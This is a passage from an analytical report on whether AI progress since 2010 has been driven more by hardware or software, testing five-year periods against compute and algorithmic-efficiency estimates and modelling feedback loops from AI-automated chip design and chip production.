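Between the first two rows, compute rises tenfold and capability rises 100-fold. The algorithms are the same throughout, so the whole increase comes from compute. An analyst who calculates software efficiency as a residual would find that it also rose tenfold, and would wrongly credit software with half the growth. Once C passes 1,000, the algorithms become the limit, and capability rises only in proportion to compute.

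The model also implies that if compute stops growing, an algorithmic breakthrough, whether from people or AI, would have no effect until someone built more chips. For example, with C fixed at 10, raising Z from 1,000 to a million leaves capability at 100.

Real methods probably fall between this extreme model and the plain product. In the earlier example of transformers measured against an LSTM, compute grew while the algorithms stayed the same, and about a quarter of the logarithmic growth appeared to be software progress, compared with half in the extreme model.

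### Would researchers adapt to a shortage?

Researchers may have favoured large-scale methods only because compute was growing. Cunningham and colleagues argue that researchers do not already know how to build superintelligence if they had far more compute than anyone has, because they have little reason to look for algorithms they cannot run and no way to confirm that such algorithms work. A long shortage of chips could then redirect research towards small runs, an effect economists call directed technical change.

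If so, software progress on fixed compute could be faster than 1.5-fold a year, because that rate comes from a period when leading laboratories had little need to specialise in small runs. An AI system asked to improve itself without extra hardware could also exceed that rate.

Whether redirecting research would work depends on how many good small-scale methods remain to be found, which we cannot tell from the historical data. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the transformer looked only a few times better than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and that some methods might even make small models worse while improving large ones. A laboratory short of compute could miss these methods. Redirected research would therefore have to make up for the large-scale ideas that nobody could test, as well as those that nobody could use.

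### Compute for experiments

Hardware also affects software progress indirectly, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A change to a network's design may seem promising but fail in training, so the only sure test is to train a network with it. Experiments and other research take most of the R&D compute at the laboratories for which figures are known.

How much this matters depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for fewer experiments. They might choose experiments more carefully or learn as much from smaller ones. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1 they are complements, so that a shortage of either limits the result. In a common formula, research effort R depends on research compute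 X and the number of researchers H:

R = [γX^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. With γ at one half and compute fixed, adding researchers has these effects:

| Researchers | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 4.3× | 1.8× |
| 1,000× | 266× | 2.0× |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers can't do more than double the effort.

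Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of people and compute, then

ln(X / H) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, laboratories would use about six times as much compute per employee. This implies that people and compute replace each other easily.

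They then tried a version in which useful experiments have to grow with the frontier. This model measures a laboratory's research compute by the number of near-frontier training runs it could support. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

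The same history produces both results because compute got cheaper while frontier models got bigger. If the price of a FLOP halves while frontier runs grow tenfold, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories bought far more FLOP as the price fell, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But they also kept paying for frontier-sized experiments as the price of those experiments rose faster than wages, which suggests they could not do without them.

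The first version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis fails a simple check. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but doing so changed the estimate completely. The second version has worse data than the first. Nobody publishes research compute for every company and year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption would distort the estimate if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it was wrong by a constant factor. It also makes the number of frontier experiments a company could run constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship the second version is meant to measure.

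Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both researchers, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models how AI could replace human researchers. It accepts that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves this bottleneck out of its calculations.

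Substitution would also give less independence from hardware if AI systems did the research, since they need chips for inference. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. How much software progress this inference produces is unclear. When METR set AI agents to speed up nanoGPT training, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

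### Hardware's role beyond its log share

Assumed figures can illustrate how large the indirect effect could be. In the earlier five-year example, physical compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so the hardware share is 59 percent. We also assume here that research effort grows threefold a year, and that experimental compute makes up 60 percent of research spending and staff the other 40 percent, though the true shares are unknown.

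Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 percent. They also estimate, very roughly, that software efficiency grows about as fast as research effort in the long run. With a staff elasticity of 0.4, freezing experimental compute while staff numbers keep tripling each year would slow the growth of research effort, and eventually of software efficiency, from threefold to about 1.55-fold (3^0.4) a year. Over five years at that rate, software efficiency would rise ninefold instead of 243-fold.

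If training compute stopped growing as well, effective compute would rise by 0.95 orders of magnitude instead of 5.88, a loss of 84 percent. The loss would come more slowly in practice, because software growth would take time to fall to its new rate. The loss would be larger if some of the remaining software gains needed bigger training runs, or if experiments became harder to replace as they grew scarcer.

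If software research needed no compute and its gains were the same at every scale, the loss in this example would equal the log share, 59 percent. The loss is larger if software progress depends on compute in either way, unless researchers respond to the shortage of compute by finding better small-scale methods than they otherwise would have.

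## Testing five-year periods, with results since 2010

A five-year period counts as hardware-driven if effective compute grew at least a hundredfold and physical compute supplied most of that growth. Ordinary improvement in chips cannot reach this working threshold, though the exact figure of 100 is arbitrary. The definition can be read in three ways, each stricter than the last.

| Reading | What must happen within five years |
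|---|---|
| Broad | Effective compute grows at least 100-fold, and the hardware share exceeds one half |
| Strict | The broad reading holds, and physical compute alone grows at least 100-fold |
| Automation | The strict reading holds, and most of the hardware growth comes from AI-run chip design and automated manufacturing |

If physical compute grows 50-fold and software efficiency grows 5-fold in a five-year period, effective compute grows 250-fold, and the period meets the broad reading but not the strict one. The automation reading separates growth in which machines design and make the extra hardware from growth in which people buy more hardware.

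All three readings use the log share, which credits software with any gain that appears only in larger training runs. The test is therefore somewhat biased against hardware.

### Deriving the thresholds

A hundredfold gain over five years is two orders of magnitude, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. This is equivalent to growing by a factor of 10^0.4, or 2.51, each year and doubling every nine months.

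The hardware share exceeds one half when

log C / (log C + log A) > 1/2

where C and A now stand for the growth factors of physical compute and software efficiency over the five years. If effective compute has grown at all, this simplifies to C > A. The share test only asks whether physical compute grew faster than software efficiency. If effective compute grew exactly 100-fold, physical compute must have supplied more than 10-fold, or 1.58-fold a year. The requirement rises with the total:

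| Growth in effective compute over five years | Physical compute needed for a half share | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 10× | 1.58× |
| 10,000× | 100× | 2.51× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 3.98× |

Physical compute can thus grow several hundredfold in a period that still fails, because software grew even faster.

Hardware growth from Moore's law alone can never pass the test. Doubling every two years gives 5.7-fold growth in five years. For hardware to keep more than half the credit, software must contribute less than 5.7-fold growth, so effective compute grows less than 32-fold, which is short of the 100-fold threshold. Software progress fast enough to push the total past 100-fold would leave hardware with less than half the credit.

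### The procedure

1. Choose one series for physical compute, such as the largest training runs or installed capacity, and use it throughout.
2. For each calendar year, write down the growth of physical compute and of software efficiency in orders of magnitude.
3. For every run of five consecutive years, add up the yearly figures for each factor.
4. Check whether the two sums together reach 2, whether physical compute supplied more than half of the total and, for the strict reading, whether physical compute reached 2 by itself.
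5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times with growth rates drawn at random from their uncertainty ranges. The fraction of repetitions in which a period passes is the probability that it qualifies.

Quarterly estimates from Epoch AI of the computing power of all available NVIDIA chips make it possible to try the first steps on real data. From one year's end to the next, the total grew as follows:

| Year | Growth | OOM |
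|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.4× | 0.97 |
| 2019 | 2.1× | 0.32 |
| 2020 | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| 2021 | 2.4× | 0.39 |
| 2022 | 2.6× | 0.41 |
| 2023 | 1.7× | 0.22 |
| 2024 | 2.7× | 0.44 |

Physical compute grew by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300-fold, over the five years from 2018 to 2022. It grew about 54-fold over the five years from 2019 to 2023, and 72-fold from 2020 to 2024. Only the first period reaches the hundredfold mark, because it includes 2018.

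That year's growth comes mostly from incomplete data. The series shows no computing power before 2017, although researchers had been training networks on NVIDIA chips for years, so the starting total is much too low.

Software has no comparable yearly series. *Algorithmic progress in language models* let its estimated rate change at the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 break made a pronounced difference, and the data were too weak to rule out smaller changes. In practice, step 2 means entering the same software rate for several years in a row.

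### Where the procedure misleads

The years 2010 to 2025 contain twelve five-year periods, but at most three of them can be chosen without overlap. Neighbouring periods share four of their five years, so one exceptional year can make up to five periods count as hardware-driven. A claim that "most five-year periods since 2010 were hardware-driven" would therefore rest on far fewer than twelve independent observations.

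Estimates of growth in training compute can depend heavily on the model chosen as the starting point. In the list of models that Epoch AI uses for its trend since 2010, a vision network from May 2010 took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to train and a language model from that September took 5.4 × 10^16, or 154 times as much. An analyst who measured growth from one model to another could therefore change the result more than a hundredfold by choosing a different starting model from the same year.

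Outliers in the middle of the record cause the same problem. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from DeepMind, used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, most of it to simulate games. Epoch AI found that compute for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 without these two, and 3.3-fold with them. Over five years, those rates compound to 1,300-fold and 390-fold. A fixed rule, such as starting every period on 1 January and reporting all of them, at least prevents anyone from choosing the most convenient dates.

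A fitted trend avoids dependence on individual models, but it spreads sudden jumps over years with little change. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. But it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Applying the 49 percent rate to a period that ended in mid-2024 would count a 1.8-fold hardware gain that had not yet happened.

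Fitting a separate trend to each short period works poorly because short periods contain few models. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Compounded over five years, that interval runs from 8-fold to more than 200,000-fold.

There is also a delay between making chips and releasing a model trained on them, because developers have to install the chips, train the model for months and test it. If chips sold in December 2024 contributed to a model released in late 2025, a period that ends in 2024 includes the chips but not the model. If this delay changes during a period, it can alter the result in a borderline case. NVIDIA's total grew about 2.3-fold a year, so if the delay had shortened by six months between 2020 and 2024, the computing power in use would have grown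 1.5 times as much as the computing power delivered, or about 109-fold instead of 72-fold.

Building datacentres takes even longer. Epoch AI estimates about two years for a gigawatt-scale one, so spending can rise well before usable capacity does.

### Results for the largest training runs

The table below applies the test to three non-overlapping periods, using the largest training runs as the measure of physical compute. Each period includes its first and last calendar years.

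| Period and assumption | Physical compute | Software efficiency | Effective compute | Hardware share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 16,000× | 100× | 1.6 million× | 68% | Strict |
| 2015–2019 | 5,800× | 140× | 800,000× | 64% | Strict |
| 2020–2024, software at 3× a year | 3,100× | 240× | 760,000× | 59% | Strict |
| 2020–2024, software at 10× a year | 3,100× | 100,000× | 310 million× | 41% | Fails |
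| Moore's law, no software progress | 5.7× | 1× | 5.7× | 100% | Fails |
| Moore's law, software at 2.7× a year | 5.7× | 140× | 810× | 26% | Fails |

The compute figure for 2010–2014 uses 6.9-fold annual growth, the rate Epoch AI found between 2010 and June 2020 for models that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. The figure for 2015–2019 uses 6.9-fold for three years and 4.2-fold for the last two, to reflect the slowdown around 2018. This is approximate, because the 6.9-fold average already includes some of the slower years. Growth may have been faster at first because early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could expand them quickly. Past about 10^22 FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters.

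The software rate for 2010–2014 is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition, a doubling every nine months. Their data begin in 2012, so applying the rate to 2010 and 2011 is an extrapolation. The slower rate that Hernandez and Brown measured from AlexNet onwards would raise the hardware share to 79 percent. The result would reverse only if software had improved more than 6.9-fold a year, and no estimate for that period is close to that rate.

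Hardware's lead over software in 2015–2019 is also fairly secure. Compute grew an average of 5.7-fold a year, more than twice the 2.7-fold software rate for language models. Including the AlphaGo programs lowers compute growth to 5.1-fold. Software would lead, however, if its true rate were at the upper end of its 95 percent interval, 6.3-fold.

The fitted trend for 2020–2024 can be checked against individual models. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 a little over five years later. That is a 1,700-fold increase, or 4.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI* puts the growth since 2020 much higher, at roughly 10,000-fold, because it follows the trend among the five largest models, and GPT-3 was far above that trend when it appeared. Both estimates put the growth in physical compute well above the hundredfold mark. The hardware share is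 still uncertain, because hardware contributed more than software if software improved 3-fold a year, but not if it improved 10-fold.

A software rate of 10-fold for the whole of 2020–2024 is probably too high, because most of the evidence for such a rate comes from the later years. The capability trend with a bend in April 2024, discussed earlier, implied software growth of 2-fold a year before the bend and 15-fold after it, with compute growing 4-fold. Adding up those rates year by year gives:

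| Period | Hardware share |
|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 67% |
| 2020–2024 | 58% |
| 2021–2025 | just under 50% |

On these figures, the most recent complete period, 2021–2025, narrowly fails the test, although hardware grew at the same rate in all three periods. But the acceleration in software is uncertain, and if it did not happen, 2021–2025 passes too.

### The chance that hardware grew faster

The last step of the procedure replaces single software rates with a range. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 10-fold a year with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, fits a lognormal distribution, because 10 is five times 2 and a fifth of 50. The logarithm of the growth rate then follows a bell curve centred on ln 10, or 2.30. In a bell curve, 80 percent of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is

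s = ln(50 / 10) / 1.28 = 1.26

With physical compute growing 5-fold a year, hardware keeps more than half the credit if software grows more slowly than that. The probability is

P(software < 5×) = Φ((ln 5 − ln 10) / 1.26) = Φ(−0.55) ≈ 0.29

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. So there is about a 29 percent chance that software grew more slowly than compute. Growth in physical compute is large enough to meet both hundredfold conditions in practically every draw, so 29 percent is also the chance of meeting the strict reading.

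Uncertainty about the compute trend hardly changes the probability, which stays at about 29 percent when the compute growth rate is drawn from Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold.

The result is more sensitive to the centre of the software range. If the centre were 7-fold, with the same proportional spread, the probability would be 39 percent, and it would reach 50 percent only at 5-fold. Ho's guess is about recent software progress, so the 29 percent applies to a five-year period with that rate throughout, not to 2010–2014 or 2015–2019.

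Ho's interval expresses uncertainty about a typical rate, so each repetition should use one random draw for all five years. Drawing a new rate for each year would treat uncertainty about the trend as random variation from year to year. High and low values would then partly cancel, and the probability would fall to 11 percent.

Using the threefold estimate would lead to a different conclusion. If the upper half of the original range in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from 2.7-fold to 6.3-fold, is treated as lognormal, there is a 92 percent chance that software grew more slowly than 5-fold. Ho lists a wider interval for the same study in an appendix to his review, recalculated with updated data, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold with a central value of 3. With this interval, the same calculation gives 63 percent.

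These probabilities of 29, 63 and 92 percent are all based on the same hardware growth, so more accurate chip counts would do little to narrow the gap between them. A better estimate of the return to compute would narrow it far more.

### Results for installed capacity

Installed capacity is a stricter test of whether the growth came from new hardware, because a laboratory cannot raise it by using more of its existing chips for one training run.

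Epoch AI finds 3.3-fold annual growth across all major chip designers in a series that starts in 2022. The series does not yet cover five full years, but extrapolating that rate gives 390-fold growth in five years, which would be well above the strict threshold. If software grows 3-fold a year, the hardware share is 52 percent, and if it grows 10-fold, the share is 34 percent. Ho's distribution gives a 19 percent chance that software grew more slowly than 3.3-fold a year.

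| Measure of physical compute | Growth per year | Share, software at 3× | Share, software at 10× | Chance of a share above half, under Ho's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5× | 59% | 41% | 29% |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 4.3× | 57% | 39% | 25% |
| Installed capacity, all designers | 3.3× | 52% | 34% | 19% |
| NVIDIA chips only, 2020–2024 | 2.35× | 44% | 27% | 12% |

Only the NVIDIA row has five years of recorded capacity, and it does not qualify. Its 72-fold growth is below the strict threshold, and physical compute grew more slowly than software even if software progress was 2.7-fold a year. It would meet the broad reading only if software progress were below 2.35-fold a year.

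However, the 72-fold growth figure for 2020–2024 may be too low. The sales estimates in Epoch AI's newer dataset imply that by the end of 2023 NVIDIA had sold just over a million H100-equivalents of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. The older series shows less than half that amount in place at the time. Using the newer Hopper figures would raise growth to nearly 90-fold, and adding the first 200,000 Blackwell chips would bring it close to 100-fold. NVIDIA's total also omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

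Rounding can change the result when growth is this close to the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives two growth rates from autumn 2026, 2.5-fold a year for quarterly chip sales and 2.6-fold for 8-bit capacity, which compound to 98-fold and 119-fold over five years. It makes more sense to call both borderline than to say that only the second qualifies.

For 2020–2024, then, training runs meet the strict reading if software improved about threefold a year, but NVIDIA's installed capacity does not.

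### Longer runs, bigger budgets and automation

Longer training runs explain part of the gap between the largest runs and installed capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, or 5.4-fold over five years. Dividing the 2020–2024 total by 5.4 leaves about 580-fold growth in physical compute, still well above 100-fold.

The hardware share is less robust. Compute grew 5-fold a year, and dividing out the 1.4-fold growth in run length leaves about 3.6-fold from chips and all other sources. With software at 3-fold, these sources supply 47 percent of the growth in effective compute. The period therefore passes under the usual definition of physical compute, which includes run length, but without run length the hardware share falls below half.

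The number of chips was the largest of the remaining sources. Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of the growth in frontier training compute to it, or 48 percent among the five largest models. Better utilisation added little. Utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with usable estimates, but the main analysis excludes it because the sample was so small.

The automation reading depends on what made those extra chips possible. By the same square-root rule, if physical compute grows 100-fold, AI-run design and automated manufacturing must supply more than 10-fold of it. For the 3,100-fold growth of 2020–2024, they would have to supply more than 56-fold.

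Better chips could not have done this even if AI had designed all of them. At the 49 percent annual improvement found since 2023, performance per dollar would rise 7.3-fold in five years. That figure is generous for 2020–2024 because it includes Blackwell chips, which mostly arrived later. Human engineers were also responsible for much of the improvement.

The rest would have to come from automated factories making far more chips, but budget growth already explains most of the increase. *Trends in AI* puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, that compounds to about 525-fold, or 78 percent of the logarithmic growth in physical compute at 5-fold a year. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending.

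Sales of NVIDIA's H100 and the closely related H200 show this on a smaller scale. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales rose 11-fold, from about 57,000 chips in early 2023 to 649,000 in the second quarter of 2024. Performance per dollar across AI chips hardly changed during that time. If automation had made the extra chips possible by cutting production costs, prices might have fallen. This is not conclusive, because strong demand can keep prices high while costs fall, but buyers clearly paid for most of the increase with larger budgets.

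People also ran the expansion. Managers decided to build more datacentres, construction crews built them, and engineers designed the chips and started up the production lines. Chip factories already used machines to move and process silicon wafers before 2020, so the presence of automation alone does not satisfy the reading. Automation would have to account for most of the increase in output, including growth that human workers and larger budgets could not have achieved without it.

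## How AI-designed chips and automated factories could speed up hardware growth

People designed the chips, built the factories and raised the money behind all the hardware growth since 2010. AI could take over much of this work, creating two feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which are used to train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and chips, which also lead to more and better AI. Most chip research and design is done on computers, while production also requires machines, raw materials and physical labour.

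### What each loop does and how long it takes

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes both loops. It defines chip technology to include the research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. If AI did all of this work, existing factories could make faster chips. Chip production covers everything from mining raw materials to building and running factories, and robots would have to do the physical work.

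| Loop | What AI does | What comes out | Delay before it returns as better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, for comparison | Improves algorithms, data and training | More ability from the same chips | About 3 months to train a new leading model |
| Chip technology | Does chip research and design | Faster chips from existing factories | Months to adapt the factories, then many months to make a stock of chips |
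| Chip production | Runs robots that build and operate factories | More chips | Years to build new factories |

The delay also varies within each loop. A factory can often start making a new NVIDIA design immediately, but ASML has to build and install an improved machine before anyone can print chips with it. Advances in basic materials science can take much longer to reach production. In chip production, the delay is longer if AI automates not just the final assembly of a factory but also the manufacture of the machines inside it and of the machines that make those machines.

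A faster chip design raises total computing capacity by less than it speeds up each new chip, because older chips are still in use. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing capacity and its factories add another 100 in a year. If a new design doubles the speed of every chip made that year, the total reaches 300 instead of 200, or 1.5 times what it would have been.

These delays limit how many turns fit into a five-year test. Five years is enough for three turns of the chip technology loop if each takes 18 months, but only one round of factory building if a new factory takes three years. Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays, but the first few turns would have to happen at roughly the current speed.

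The essay also predicts that AI will automate software research first, then chip technology and finally chip production. Chip engineers often learn their skills from one another, so there is less written material to train an AI on. Testing a new idea may also take a physical experiment. Production involves an even wider range of tasks, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow. By the time either hardware loop is running, software may already have been improving unusually fast for a while, which would lower the hardware share.

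### How much of the work is automated now

People still direct both chip design and chip manufacturing, although engineers use software to lay out circuits and check them for errors, and machines carry silicon wafers through the factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) wrote in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that there was no strong feedback loop yet because humans did almost all the cognitive labour of improving AI.

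AI has since become more useful in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and they see evidence that it has been rising. But the estimate relies on reports of how much AI engineers gain from the tools, and it covers AI research, not chip design.

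Claims about automated chip design often give the share of tasks that AI does, which can be larger than the share of time it saves. If AI writes 80 percent of the code that describes a company's circuits, and writing that code used to take a quarter of the design time, the company saves at most a fifth of the total. A shorter time from specification to working chip would be better evidence that AI is speeding up hardware progress, and so would chips that improve faster than their long-run trend.

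Price-performance does not clearly show such a break, because most of its recent rise came from the switch to one generation of NVIDIA chips. For datacentres, the useful measure would be hours of human work per megawatt built. Satellite images and building permits show how fast a site grows, but not how much of the work machines did.

Robots are still spreading slowly. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. At that rate, it would grow less than 1.8-fold in five years. The essay estimates that manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. About 27,000 of these were SoftBank's Pepper, probably the most widely produced model.

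### Why chip research can get harder and still pay off

Whether a loop speeds up depends on its returns to research, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill measure with a number called r. It is the number of times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential pace. If r is above 1, each doubling of research takes less time than the one before, because the AI workforce has more than doubled while the research needed for the next doubling has only doubled.

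Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to the output. Ignoring delays, the time for each successive doubling of research changes by a factor of 2^(1−r):

| r | AI labour after research doubles | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 1 | 2× | the same |
| 4 | 16× | one eighth |

Davidson and colleagues start from an r of about 5 for chips, meaning that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research and development has recently come with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, a 32-fold gain.

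This seems to conflict with a well-known finding that chip progress has become much harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Both findings can be true at once. In the simplest model with an r of 5, the growth rate of chip performance P depends on the current research effort R like this:

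growth rate of P = constant × R / P^(1/5)

Each time P doubles, the denominator rises by a factor of 2^(1/5), or 1.15, so keeping the same pace takes 15 percent more researchers. Moore's law gives 21 doublings in 42 years, so the number of researchers has to rise by a factor of 2^(21/5), or about 18. An r of 5 therefore predicts roughly the increase that Bloom and colleagues found.

The growth rates lead to the same estimate. A summary by the American Economic Association puts Moore's law at a constant 35 percent a year, and an 18-fold rise in researchers over four decades is about 7 percent a year. Chip density therefore grew about five times as fast as research effort. The two estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The table of learning rates in *The Industrial Explosion* takes its figure for Moore's law from Bloom and colleagues, and that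 figure, 0.2 doublings of research for each halving of cost, is the reciprocal of r = 5. Chip density is also a different measure from FLOP per dollar.

With human researchers, companies have to recruit and pay 15 percent more engineers just to maintain the pace of progress. AI researchers run on chips, so if chips become twice as good, the same budget runs twice as many AI researchers, when only 15 percent more are needed to maintain the pace. Progress can therefore accelerate even while research productivity keeps falling.

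### How the 65 percent estimate was reached

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the chip technology loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 65 percent. This is a judgement, reached after several adjustments to the starting value of r:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| All inputs to hardware research | about 5 |
| Only the cognitive labour, assumed to be 60% of inputs | about 3 |
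| Better chips also allow larger and more capable models | about 6 |
| Easier discoveries run out | about 4 |
| Current chip technology approaches its limits | lower, but probably still above 1 |

The largest upward adjustment doubles r. Better chips let a developer run more copies of a model and train a larger one, whose copies do more useful work per FLOP. Davidson and colleagues take the cautious end of an earlier estimate and assume that doubling the hardware doubles both the FLOP available and the useful work done per FLOP.

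The 60 percent step is more fragile because it assumes that physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment and test production, do not become more important as AI labour becomes abundant. If these inputs are hard to replace, shortages of them will limit research long before a lack of ideas does, and adding AI researchers will achieve less than an r of 3 suggests. Experimental compute poses the same problem in software research. Davidson and colleagues call their piece a rough research note. They give a 35 percent chance of no acceleration, which is large given that their central estimate for the loop is several times the threshold.

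The estimate for chip production is higher, at about 80 percent. Once robots can do all the physical work, twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new ones, which makes r equal to 1. If having more robots also improves robot technology at all, r is above 1. Scarce materials lower r because they take more work to extract as the best deposits run out.

Davidson and colleagues cite human population growth as a precedent. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from its 1960 level of 3.2 billion. More people grew more food, and they also found better ways of growing it. This shows that growth can accelerate in this way, but the acceleration took centuries, so it is weak evidence about chip factories. Davidson and colleagues expect any acceleration to end as growth nears a physical limit.

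Both probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the full probabilities are lower. They are also weak evidence about any particular five-year period, because a loop with an r of 4 but long delays might take most of the period to complete its first turn.

### When several loops run together

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose r is 0.6 for both software and chip technology. When the research done in both fields doubles, each improves by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. AI labour depends on the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of 2.3, which is more than enough to make the next doubling faster. In this simple model, progress accelerates if the r values add up to more than 1.

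Davidson and colleagues use this rule to estimate a 75 percent chance of acceleration with software and chip technology together, and a 90 percent chance with chip production added. The loops share some weaknesses. For example, both hardware loops are weaker if extra computing adds little intelligence.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) develop a more general version in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their economic model has a technological loop, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, a better chip helps software researchers run more experiments. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas.

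The paper's simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years with software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in other sectors. A singularity here is the point at which the equations give infinite growth, which physical limits would prevent in practice. The paper finds that the result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, which is hard to achieve in factories and mines.

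In the simulation, software work is automated far more than chip work, so the results offer little support for a hardware-driven period. They do suggest that modest automation of chip work could have a disproportionately large effect, because each improvement in chips also speeds up research elsewhere.

### Physical room for growth

Feedback loops can also reach physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude and that chip production could grow by about five using energy on Earth.

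The estimate for chips concerns energy efficiency, in FLOP per joule. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and the limit comes to about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits:

3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

Current chips reach about 10^13, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The present type of transistor can provide only about two of these, a factor of 200. The rest would require new technology, and nobody knows how close to the limit a working chip could come. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory exceed that limit.

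A factor of 200 is still more than enough for a five-year period, since it would last about 15 years at a doubling every two years. However, a limit on energy efficiency does not determine how cheap chips can become, because their price also depends on manufacturing costs.

Forethought estimates how far chip production could grow by asking how much more electricity AI chips could use. Datacentres consumed 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of that, or about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the total. Forethought guesses that AI's share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could then raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold. Capturing all the Sun's energy from space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

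The first hundredfold increase in hardware could in principle come from giving AI a larger share of existing electricity, without building new power stations, but other users would have to give up a tenth or more of the world's supply. AI's power use has risen quickly since the calculation, so there is now less room for this kind of growth.

Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. If hardware and software both reached their limits on Earth, hardware would supply 11 of 23 orders of magnitude, or 48 percent of the growth. Across the range for software, the hardware share would be between 42 and 55 percent. Physical limits therefore leave hardware and software similar room to grow, and the order in which the loops start matters more for any one period.

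### An industry that builds itself

*The Industrial Explosion* divides growth in production into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It could watch each job through phones or other devices with cameras and give advice in real time, and it could also plan the work of whole factories. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

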